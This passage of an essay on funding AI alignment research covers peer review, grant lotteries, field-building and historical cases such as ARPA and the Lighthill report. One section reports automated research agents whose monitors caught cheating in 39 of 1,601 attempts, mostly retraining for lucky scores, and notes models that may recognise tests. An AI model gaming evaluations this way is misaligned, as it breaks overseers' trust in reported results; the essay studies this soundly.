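Averaging their scores would make things worse by hiding the disagreement. Say the honesty project is worth 10 points if today's failures are a good guide to tomorrow's, and nothing if they aren't. A reviewer who is 90 per cent confident that they are will give it 9, and one who is 10 per cent confident will give it 1. The average is 5, the same as for a dull project they both rate at 5. Adding more reviewers from each side would make the average more reliable, but it still wouldn't distinguish the two projects.

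A funder could avoid some of this by asking separately whether the project would succeed if its assumptions are right and whether those assumptions are right. The rival camps might well agree on the first question. No panel can settle the second today, so the funder should deal with it openly at level 2, when it divides the money between approaches. Otherwise each reviewer will settle it privately at level 3, and the applicant's chances will depend on who is on the panel.

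Bad taste in projects won't necessarily improve with time either. A chemist who backs the wrong reaction finds out when it fails, but alignment researchers can learn only from today's models, and the systems they worry about most do not exist yet. A method may work on every model so far and fail on the first one capable enough to recognise a test.

A smaller version of this problem has already come up. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker one as supervisor, a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. On their scale, 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 means it reaches its full ability. According to Anthropic, two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days. After five more days the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder reported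 in its headline that the results then vanished in production. A reviewer who had backed the winning methods would have seemed an excellent judge when they were tested on the experiment's small models, but a much weaker one when they were tried on a commercial model.

### When trying is cheaper than judging

Taste may matter less than it used to for failures that a computer can score. Chen and colleagues gave automated researchers ten such failures to work on, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with harmful requests) and reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success, as the boat in the racing game did.

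For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small model on one chip for about half an hour, and an evaluator it could not tamper with scored the outcome. The five agents could see and build on one another's results, as the helpers do in Polanyi's jigsaw.

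The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one a method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 on one test closes 60 per cent of the gap to a perfect score of 1, and one that improves from 0.60 to 0.66 on another closes 15 per cent. The evaluator combined these results using a geometric mean, which here gives √(0.60 × 0.15) = 0.30. A method that made no progress on one of the tests scored zero overall, so an agent could not win by doing well on a single test. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

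The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, they also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those cases, an agent had retrained the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

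For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked in AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to propose a method, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people were paid $150.

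The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. If 150 attempts and four attempts come from the same bell curve of quality, the best of the 150 will typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of the four about 1. The agents would therefore have won even if their individual ideas were no better than the researchers'. Eight hours is also very little time to work out a research idea, and people at the leading companies may have had stronger ones.

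The more telling comparison involved 60 new runs. In half of them, the agents had to start from one of the human ideas, though they could drop it after a fair try. In the other half, they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the researchers' taste, at least in the form of a single written idea, gave the agents no advantage over choosing for themselves.

This makes sense when an experiment takes half an hour, because you can try every method rather than guess which will work. It doesn't carry over to problems without a benchmark. No computer can score a solution to ARC's diamond puzzle every half-hour, and a person who judged the agents' attempts might miss the errors that matter. Even on the ten measurable failures, the agents relied on people to decide what to measure. They also tried few new ideas. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods were variations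 on one published technique.

Public funders should therefore put less effort into choosing between methods for problems that already have good tests, and more into choosing and building tests. A grant for another method of reducing flattery would compete with automated agents that cost $4 an hour, whereas a grant for a reliable measure of a neglected failure could give such agents a target for thousands of attempts.

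AI models could also review proposals, and a funder should test them as it tests people, by comparing their forecasts with later results. Agreement between two copies of one model would be no evidence that they were right, as with the committees that counted references, even though the copies would probably agree more often than two professors do. A single model that reviewed every proposal would also repeat the same mistake across all of them.

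### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't rank the best proposals, a funder can use a partial lottery. Reviewers reject the weak proposals and sometimes pick out a few that are clearly the best, and the funder draws the remaining winners at random. Fang and colleagues suggested something similar for NIH, in which reviewers would choose the top 20 per cent of proposals and the agency would draw the winners from those. A draw among all applicants would be even cheaper, but DORA (2025), a campaign for better research assessment, noted in a comparison of methods that it ignores differences in quality and gives no feedback.

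New Zealand's Health Research Council was among the first to award grants by draw, though the draw settled only three to eleven grants a year, according to the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder. In 2017 the foundation added its own draw to a scheme for risky ideas. Its evaluators interviewed grant holders and compared awards from before and after the change. They concluded that the method suits unconventional research, can make the winners more diverse and lowers the risk of bias. According to EMBO, the European life sciences organisation, the Swiss National Science Foundation uses a statistical ranking to decide which proposals are too close to call and should go into a draw. Its panel members had mixed feelings at first but were coming to accept the draw.

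In a larger British trial, the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has drawn lots since 2022 to award its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000. Every application that its fellows judge good enough enters the draw. In the 2025–26 round, 244 of more than 1,200 applications won. After the first four rounds, Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, and that rejected applicants took the news better. The academy extended the draw to a second scheme in autumn 2024.

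These trials show that a partial lottery is workable and can change who applies, but they provide much less evidence about whether it makes the research better or worse. A £10,000 grant for archive visits is also very different from a £450,000 alignment project, where a minister might find it awkward to explain that a good proposal had lost a draw.

A lottery would also have to allow for the rival agendas. If a funder used average scores to decide which proposals entered the draw, it could exclude a project that only one camp admires. Letting each reviewer enter one proposal, whatever the others think, would give such projects a chance. This rule would favor proposals with a champion, as ARPA-E's directors do, without depending on a director.

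The best reason to try a draw in alignment funding is that it would finally allow a proper test of reviewers' taste. Suppose a fund has 100 finalists and money for 60. Reviewers pick 30 clear winners, reject 20, and put the other 50 into a draw for the last 30 places. Before the draw, they record how likely they think each of the 50 is to succeed. Because the draw is random, the fund will support some projects the reviewers doubted and some they liked, and can later see which did better. The fund would need about three rounds of this size to detect a difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent, the same difference as in the trial of grant terms suggested earlier.

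## Can public money create a lasting field of alignment research?

A fund could choose every project well and still leave no field behind if its grant holders went back to their old subjects when the money ran out. Suppose a mathematician has just finished her doctorate and written two good papers on alignment. A research grant pays her for a year or two, but it doesn't provide the other things she needs to stay in the subject. She needs colleagues whose problems are close enough to hers that they can use her results. For her third paper, she needs a journal that can find competent reviewers and that hiring committees respect. She also needs a permanent post in a department where she can teach a course and train students. Without these, her safest choice is to return to the mathematics her department already values.

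### What it costs to move a scientist

New fields take their first members from old ones, so it matters how much money it takes to get scientists to change subjects. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates this for biomedical research. NIH lets most applicants choose their own topics, but it also issues targeted calls, each offering about $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow subject such as childhood brain tumours. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps in the research they fund, and a government might issue one for alignment for the same reason.

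Myers compared the scientists who applied to each call with those who could have applied but didn't. He measured how close their earlier papers were to the call's topic, using software that rates two texts as similar when they share rare subjects. Scientists who work further from the topic give up more by applying, because they have to buy equipment, learn new methods and put other ideas aside. If they apply only when much more money is on offer, the extra money is a rough measure of what the move costs them. Myers also allowed for competition, since a large sum is worth less to an applicant who expects many rivals.

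Closeness to the topic mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Changing direction by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in expected funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the working-paper abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

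It takes a lot of money to change a scientist's research slightly. In an appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually similar next project, while testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. The two projects differ by about one standard deviation. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers 2019), a summary for the London School of Economics, puts the price of a 30 per cent change in a scientist's work at roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant.

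Myers also compared winners with scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had a worse chance of funding because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers moved closer to the call's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. Targeted calls may still be worth the extra cost, because he found that they attracted more productive scientists.

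The Alignment Project had £27 million for 800 applicants, so the average applicant could expect:

£27 million ÷ 800 ≈ £34,000

Quadrupling each grant would not change this figure, because only a quarter as many applicants would win. If Myers's ratio held for alignment, moving the typical applicant one standard deviation further would take a fund of £108 million, or more if the larger fund attracted more applicants. The actual fund would pay for only nine changes of 30 per cent, at $4 million (about £3 million) each.

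These figures may be too pessimistic for alignment. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas an economist who studies incentives can start work on AI with little new equipment. A fund also needs only the scientists most willing to move, who would do so for less money than average. But moving from pure mathematics to alignment is a much bigger step than moving from one vaccine to another. The finding most likely to carry over is that a topic's closeness to scientists' existing work matters more than money, so a fund can attract more good people by describing problems near that work than by raising its grants. AISI did this when it wrote a separate part of its agenda for each discipline.

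### Movement or relabelling

A funding call that is close to researchers' existing work also makes it easier for them to take the money without changing their research. A statistician who studies outliers could add a paragraph about deceptive AI to an old proposal and continue the same work.

Nanotechnology is the best-known case. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, describe how umbrella terms like this connect varied research to a promise that politicians will pay for. Scientists working under the label also face pressure to be useful, which can change their work as well as how it is described. The physicist Richard Jones was once asked what nanoscientists would do if the money ran out. His first reaction, he wrote in Soft Machines' *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, was that nothing would change, and he found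 it tempting to assume they would just relabel their work again.

Studies of targeted grants give some support to that suspicion. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) followed scientists who applied to targeted calls from a Swedish foundation. The applicants' published research moved towards the topic of the call more than that of similar scientists who had not applied. But rejected applicants moved about as much as the winners, so the grant itself made little visible difference. Writing a proposal may have given applicants ideas and collaborators that they kept, or they may have been moving towards the topic already.

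*Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* by RoRI, an institute that studies research funding, reports a similar result for Norway and Switzerland. Papers crediting a targeted grant did have a more distinctive focus. But across everything the grant holders published, topics shifted gradually, and about as much as they did for scientists with ordinary grants. We would expect this if scientists treat a targeted grant as a side project. The evidence is mixed, because Myers did find a difference between winners and losers. All three studies also rely on published text, which can't fully separate a new subject from new vocabulary.

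Relabelling isn't always a waste. Silverstein and De Luca developed their predictable optimiser before the Alignment Project paid to test it, and it could turn out to be what alignment needs. Money is wasted when a funder pays for new research and gets work that would have happened anyway. A reviewer could check for this by covering the proposal's introduction and asking whether the experiments, proofs or data would differ if the applicant had never heard of alignment.

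AISI could also repeat the Swedish comparison, using the 41 shortlisted teams it turned down. If those teams are doing as much alignment research in 2029 as the 60 winners, the call for proposals or the applicants' own interests mattered more than the grants. If neither group is doing any, the fund paid for projects without creating a lasting field.

### Computing, molecular biology and cancer

When J. C. R. Licklider took charge of ARPA's new computing office in 1962, hardly any American university had a computer science department. He and his successors gave large, multi-year grants to a few universities, such as MIT, Stanford and the Carnegie Institute of Technology. The grants paid for computers and technical staff as well as research. Students learned on those machines, met students from ARPA's other centres, and went on to teach in the new departments. At the University of Utah, David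 Evans founded a department and used ARPA's money to build a computer graphics group, whose students later co-founded Adobe, Silicon Graphics and Pixar.

In 1969 Congress restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use, and ARPA became less generous to universities. But computer science survived because it no longer depended on a single patron. It had its own degrees, and employers wanted the graduates, so universities had a reason to keep the departments open. Alignment doesn't yet bring in enough students to pay for a department, so public money would have to support its university posts for longer.

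The Rockefeller Foundation's backing of molecular biology shows that a patient funder can help create a field. Warren Weaver, a mathematician, headed the foundation's natural sciences division for more than twenty years from 1932. He wanted biologists to use the methods of physics and chemistry, and in 1938 he called the result "molecular biology", long before there was a recognised field of that name. By 1959 the foundation had spent about $25 million on the programme in the United States.

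Weaver visited laboratories himself and renewed grants for years when he trusted the scientist. He told Linus Pauling, a Caltech chemist then studying the structure of minerals, that the foundation was more interested in biological molecules. Pauling shifted his research to haemoglobin and other proteins, which took more than one grant. In 1951 he and his colleagues published the structure of the alpha helix, one of the basic shapes in proteins.

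Weaver later took pride in how many Nobel laureates he had supported early, but he chose very able people, some of whom would have succeeded without him. The historian Pnina Abir-Am has also argued that he favoured physicists' instruments over new biological ideas, and that the foundation turned down a group of theoretical biologists in Cambridge. A long-serving officer's blind spots affect funding for as long as the officer stays. Still, a chemist could plan a career around Weaver's support, which nobody can do with a programme director who leaves after four years.

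In the third case, politicians set a target before the science was ready. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled within about five years, but scientists didn't yet know what made a cell cancerous. One large programme looked for viruses that cause cancer in people, so that doctors could vaccinate against them, but most human cancers turned out not to have a viral cause.

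As the finalization thesis would have predicted, no general cure arrived in 1976 or later. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. But research on viruses led Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues to show in 1976 that a cancer gene carried by a chicken virus came from a normal chicken gene, which helped to explain how cancers start without a virus. The same expertise in viruses helped scientists identify HIV in the 1980s. The Act also expanded a network of cancer centres that still train doctors and researchers.

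A government that promised to solve alignment by 2030 might get a similar result, with useful tools, trained people and important discoveries that nobody had planned. But AI, unlike cancer, could become more dangerous while scientists are studying it.

### How large is the field?

Papers on AI safety have multiplied. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety, which here means mainly aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems, was a main goal of 34 papers in 2020, 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. The conferences also grew, so the share of papers with this goal rose less steeply, from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent.

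The purpose of the count was to show that safety research neglects harm to Black people. It also shows which safety problems researchers choose:

| Main subject, 2020–2025 | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks people can't easily check) | 113 | 5% |
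| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 37 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Control of systems that may be misaligned | 2 | 0.1% |

The count leaves out research that companies and non-profits publish on their own websites, so it probably understates the work on control and deception. It may also overstate the field's growth, because researchers who want to look relevant can relabel existing work in their abstracts. Silva counted only papers that presented safety as a main goal, but relabeled papers would also present it that way.

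*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords. If a similar share of the authors wrote about safety, that would be roughly 9,000 people.

Far fewer people work on it full-time. A rough count in 2025, based mainly on organisations' staff pages, found about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The count may well be too low, since some readers thought it missed safety staff at the big companies. But the numbers are small even there. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

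Nobody appears to have published a reliable breakdown of safety researchers across companies, non-profits and universities. The gap between 9,000 authors and 600 full-time staff suggests that most people who publish on safety work mainly on something else. Many of them are probably academics and students with other interests. Public money would have to turn some of them into long-term safety researchers.

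The split in funding is just as unclear, because companies don't publish what they spend on alignment. But Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, a non-profit outside the universities, is larger than the budgets of Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project combined.

Training is growing faster than jobs. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice the number of full-time jobs in the 2025 count. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, so plenty of people want to enter the field. They would benefit more from permanent posts after training than from another training scheme.

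### A journal that pays its reviewers

A university considering creating such a post will want evidence that the candidate's work is good. In machine learning, that evidence is usually a paper at a leading conference. Economists and mathematicians rely much more on journals, and few editors in those subjects know which alignment problems matter. The economists and mathematicians AISI tried to attract therefore had no obvious place to publish.

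The Alignment Journal is meant to fill this gap and is now open for submissions. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, announced it in *An alignment journal coming soon*. It concentrates on theory and concepts, which conferences seem to neglect, judging by the 37 papers on agent foundations. Its senior editors include the philosopher Seth Lazar and the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe as well as computer scientists.

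Academics normally review papers for nothing, and often do it late or in a hurry. The journal pays them, with a bonus for finishing early. In *An alignment journal features and policies*, the founders suggested a starting formula of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review. A reviewer would get another $100 for each week saved on a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a summary of the reviews. For an excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished two weeks early and with the summary, the payment would be:

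2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500

The founders expected to spend about $3,000 on reviewers for each paper, compared with $50,000 to $200,000 to produce a typical American research paper. At that price, reviewing 100 papers a year would cost about $300,000, or less than 1 per cent of the Alignment Project's total funding.

The summary may matter more than the payments. Most journals tell readers only that a paper passed review. Alongside each paper, this journal also publishes one reviewer's description of its strengths and weaknesses and who should read it. A hiring committee with no alignment expert could learn a good deal from this description. But authors who can't accept the summary may withdraw the paper, so a reviewer may soften a criticism to avoid losing weeks of work.

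Paying reviewers has its own problems. Some government researchers, including AISI's, may not be allowed to accept the money, although the founders planned to let reviewers give it to charity. Outsiders may also see the payments as a way for a small community to pay its friends. When the founders tried paying reviewers at an earlier conference, the reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to reply to authors afterward. Payment hasn't ended the shortage of reviewers either. The journal's home page lists four papers under review, two of which have no reviewer yet.

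The journal had philanthropic funding for its first year, and a public funder could help fund it after that. The funder could also pay for the journal to publish replications of experiments, which the founders don't yet plan to do. Researchers will rarely retest one another's methods on newer models if they can't publish the results.

### After the first grant

Suppose an economics professor wins £450,000 from the Alignment Project for one year and hires two young researchers. When the grant ends, the professor still has a salary and can carry on with the theory, but the researchers' salaries stop. AISI has not opened the second round it promised, so the researchers have to find another funder, leave the subject or join a company that may pay several times a British university salary.

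Young researchers who move to companies still use their training, because companies have to put alignment methods into practice. But if most of them leave, few will remain to teach the next generation or check the companies' work from outside.

Computing power creates a similar dependence. The Alignment Project offered credits for experiments "beyond typical academic reach" (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). The full £5 million, spread evenly over 60 projects, would come to about £83,000 each. When the credits run out, a team may have to return to smaller models, and its results may be less informative about the systems that matter. Money can't always buy access to the models themselves. Academics can examine the weights of openly released models, but they need a company's permission to examine those of most leading commercial ones.

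Whether a newcomer can stay therefore depends heavily on the type of research. Theorists with permanent posts can continue with little money, and researchers who study small or open models can manage with shared university computers. Those who need to train large models or look inside commercial ones will probably have to join a company or a well-funded non-profit, unless governments provide lasting access. DARPA's AI Forge offers university teams access to leading models, but its awards last only a year.

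ARPA's example suggests spending more of the money on people and machines that remain after a project ends. If a university post costs £150,000 a year, including overheads and a student, the Alignment Project's £27 million would pay for 36 five-year posts instead of 60 projects. There would be fewer ideas at the start, and some of the 36 researchers would disappoint, but each would have time to build a group. Five years is also about how long Myers's scientists took to drift back to their old subjects.

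Funders could also pay for researchers to move into alignment. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let a scientist change a laboratory's focus, since funders nearly always expect results. Paying an established mathematician's salary for a year to learn alignment, with no promise of a paper, would cost less than the average Alignment Project grant. RoRI's *Why researchers change direction* found that flexible grants for building capacity may allow researchers to pursue promising new directions.

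A government could make the new posts last by requiring each university to take over the salary after the fifth year, as some British fellowship schemes already do. Universities short of money would create fewer posts on those terms, and some would refuse. Those that agreed would have a reason to add alignment to their courses, because they would be paying someone to teach it.

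## Does directed funding entrench the dominant approach or help others survive?

Permanent posts help a field survive, but they also give lasting influence to whoever fills them first. A professor hired in 2027 to make language models more honest may still be reviewing proposals in 2050. If that line of research turns out to be a dead end, the field could be slow to leave it.

Paradigm capture is the tendency of funding to go to the approach that is already dominant, whatever its prospects. It can happen because reviewers were trained in that approach, because a director has committed a programme to one thesis, or because companies control the money, models and computing power that researchers need.

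### How reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school invited ideas for research on hormone-related diseases and received 150 short proposals. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly chosen proposals on a scale of 1 to 10. Applicants and reviewers did not know one another's names.

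To measure novelty, a librarian gave each proposal standard medical keywords, about twelve on average. Twelve keywords form 66 pairs. A proposal counted as more novel if more of its keyword pairs had never appeared in a published paper.

Going from the least novel to the most novel proposals was associated with a drop of about 2.7 points in score, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 3.9. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. The estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores because the researchers had full records only for applicants from the school.

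Reviewers also scored proposals close to their own research about 0.9 points lower than the most distant ones. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws. This finding doesn't fit the suspicion that experts protect their own approach. A panel of language-model researchers might judge a language-model proposal more strictly than one from an economist. But Danielle Li found the opposite at NIH, where applicants with citation links to panel members were more likely to win funding. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss the proposals together, which may leave more room for loyalty.

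If every reviewer marks an unusual proposal two points too low, the average score will be two points too low no matter how many reviewers there are. The reviewers also disagreed no more about the most novel proposals than about the others. A funder that looks for proposals with one passionate champion, as ARPA-E's directors do, may therefore find few among the most novel.

Unusual research is at a disadvantage after publication too. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. They tracked citations to more than a million articles from 2001, across all disciplines. They found that novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but less likely in the first few years. These papers also tended to appear in less prestigious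 journals.

A funder that counted citations two years after an alignment grant would therefore tend to underrate the more original projects. The same problem weakens some of the evidence for peer review. When NIH panels successfully predict which grants will lead to highly cited papers, they may partly be predicting what other scientists with the same training will like.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

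The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths become accepted because their opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. It compared the small subfields of 452 eminent scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61, with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

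After a star's death, the star's former collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. Everyone else published almost 9 per cent more, and within five years this had made up for the loss. The extra papers were unusually influential:

| How highly cited the paper became | Change in papers by people who had never worked with the star |
|---|---|
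| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 per cent | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the newcomers came from other fields, and few were the star's established rivals. They took on the subfield's central topics but drew on different earlier research.

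Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their power over grants or journals to exclude outsiders, who seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge them. But after a star died, fewer newcomers entered fields where the star's collaborators could limit access to funding or journals, or where the researchers formed a close network.

The economists warned against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences. Alignment is a younger field whose leading figures disagree in public. But it is small, and many of its senior people advise the same funders, so an economist with an unfashionable idea could easily conclude that it isn't worth trying. A public call addressed to economists can encourage them to try such ideas without removing anyone from a position of influence.

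### The case for caution

Reviewers may be right to mark down unusual proposals, since most unusual ideas are wrong. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't assign novelty at random, and conceded that very novel research might have worse prospects on average. Caution is also especially useful in alignment, where researchers can pursue a bad idea for years because no experiment clearly refutes it.

Whether caution pays depends on how much a rare success is worth. Suppose a conventional project has a 40 per cent chance of a result worth £1 million, and an unusual one has a 5 per cent chance of a result worth £10 million:

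conventional: 0.40 × £1 million = £400,000

unusual: 0.05 × £10 million = £500,000

The unusual project is the better investment if its chance of success is 5 per cent, although it will almost certainly fail. At 3 per cent, it is worth only £300,000 and the cautious reviewer is right, but no reviewer can reliably tell these two chances apart.

A funder doesn't have to make that distinction for every project. If it supports 20 independent long shots with a 5 per cent chance each, the chance that at least one will succeed is 64 per cent. It can keep the cost down by starting with small grants and giving more money to ideas that pass their first tests. Boudreau and colleagues suggested coaching reviewers on the funder's goals and giving them a measure of each proposal's novelty. That would be worth trying, though nonsensical proposals could also score well if the measure were based on new combinations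 of keywords.

### DARPA's bet on expert systems

A director can ignore cautious reviewers, but the director's own enthusiasm can have a larger effect than any panel's prejudice. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years pursuing machine intelligence. Japan had recently announced an ambitious computing project, which helped DARPA persuade Congress to fund the initiative.

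Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, planned the Strategic Computing initiative partly as "a source of patronage for his professional family", according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing: DARPA and the Quest for Machine Intelligence, 1983-1993* (2002). He wanted to build up the underlying technology and thought it foolish to promise particular applications. But DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed that a larger budget required a military pitch, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. The agency promised a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles.

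All three applications were supposed to use expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. A medical system might have a rule that a patient with a certain symptom and test result probably has a certain infection. DARPA wanted a general-purpose expert system that could be adapted to any subject, and hired two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to develop the tools.

*ARPA and SCI*, a review that quotes Roland and Shiman's history at length, gives figures that show how ambitious this was. MYCIN, a well-known medical system, had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. DARPA was aiming for systems with 30,000. At MYCIN's pace, that would have taken:

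30,000 × 20 ÷ 475 ≈ 1,260 person-years

DARPA expected better tools and faster computers to solve the problem. Computers did get faster, but nobody found a practical way to write down that much human knowledge, and the programs handled images and sound poorly. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, ended the two companies' contracts and made much wider cuts to AI research. He thought DARPA should "surf" on promising technologies, and he didn't think AI would be the next one.

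Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* reports that the goals kept changing and that DARPA tried at least eight times to impose a management scheme. But better management probably would not have produced a general-purpose expert system, because nobody knew how to build one.

DARPA did better where it supported several approaches. It funded rival designs for parallel computers, which do many calculations at once, and helped establish a technology that modern AI depends on. It also funded early statistical speech recognition. According to Roland and Shiman, a planning program called DART saved the military more during the first Gulf War than the whole initiative had cost.

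One of DARPA's most useful investments was MOSIS, a service that manufactured computer chips for researchers and students without requiring DARPA to choose an approach. Users could send in a design and receive a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars. MOSIS made chips for 1,880 projects in 1989. An alignment funder could similarly give small teams easy access to computing power and leading models, whatever they wanted to test.

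Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, which learn from data instead of following rules written by experts. DARPA can't fairly be blamed for not foreseeing this in 1983, when computers were far too slow to train anything similar. But the difficulty of predicting such a shift is a good reason not to let one director's forecast decide which approaches survive. Safeguarded AI also began as a bet on one thesis, although alignment researchers had other funders when ARIA changed its mind.

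### The Lighthill report

A decade before Strategic Computing, the doubts of one person, James Lighthill, contributed to the opposite result in Britain. The Science Research Council, then the main funder of science at British universities, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Edinburgh, one of the two main centres for AI, also wanted an expensive American computer. The council asked Lighthill, a mathematician famous for his work on fluids, to assess the field.

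Lighthill had never worked on AI. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and called the result a "highly personal view". *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) cites archival records of his bill, which came to £491.40 for 39 days at £12.60 a day. The council published his survey, with four replies, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He approved of advanced automation, which had clear practical uses, and of using computers to study the brain. The third part, which he called building robots, was supposed to connect the other two and included much of the basic research on AI. He thought this research had achieved little and doubted that AI was a coherent field.

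According to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), funding for basic AI research in Britain then dried up quickly. A later introduction to the report describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost ten years. The next major British effort followed a review meeting in 1982. By then, Japan's plans had also alarmed the government.

It is hard to say how much of this Lighthill caused. The Edinburgh department was already divided by quarrels over administration and access to computers, and one of its leading members, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, largely agreed with Lighthill. Agar found that the council had suggested a direction to Lighthill before he started, so it may have wanted a respectable reason to do what it already had in mind.

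Lighthill was also right to warn that many AI programs would fail on realistic tasks because of the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. A program that considers ten options at each of 20 steps has 10^20 sequences to search. DARPA's expert systems ran into the same problem in the 1980s. But the failure of existing methods did not show that nobody would find better ones, and basic research was the most likely way to find them.

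Critics complained about Lighthill's qualifications. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointed out that Lighthill had claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and had cited no specific papers. The council had deliberately chosen an outsider because the experts had an interest in getting more money. A government reviewing alignment research would face the same problem, since most of the people who understand the research best depend on funding for it.

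The more serious mistake was to give one opinion so much weight when researchers had few other places to apply. Peer review did not prevent this, because the council could turn against the subject at level 2 while its panels continued to judge individual proposals at level 3. A government can reduce this danger by asking several reviewers with different views to report separately, and by ensuring that no single funder can shut down a field.

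### Companies' money and models

Companies can narrow a field without rejecting anyone's proposal, because researchers choose projects that can get them money, computing power and jobs. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that the range of topics in AI preprints widened as researchers found new uses for deep learning, the training of large neural networks, but then levelled off and perhaps began to shrink. Companies worked on a narrower set of topics than universities and public bodies did, emphasising language, computer vision and information retrieval. Elite American universities that often collaborated with companies also had comparatively narrow interests.

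That was before ChatGPT. The pattern also doesn't prove that companies caused the narrowing, since universities may have worked with companies because the two already shared interests. A field should also narrow somewhat when it finds a method that works, as AI did with deep learning.

Companies' control over AI models has grown much faster than their share of research papers. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in 2023 that companies built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one author from a company rose only from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses a broader category of "notable" models, attributed nearly 90 per cent of new ones in 2024 to companies. University researchers still write most of the papers, but they increasingly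 write about systems owned by companies.

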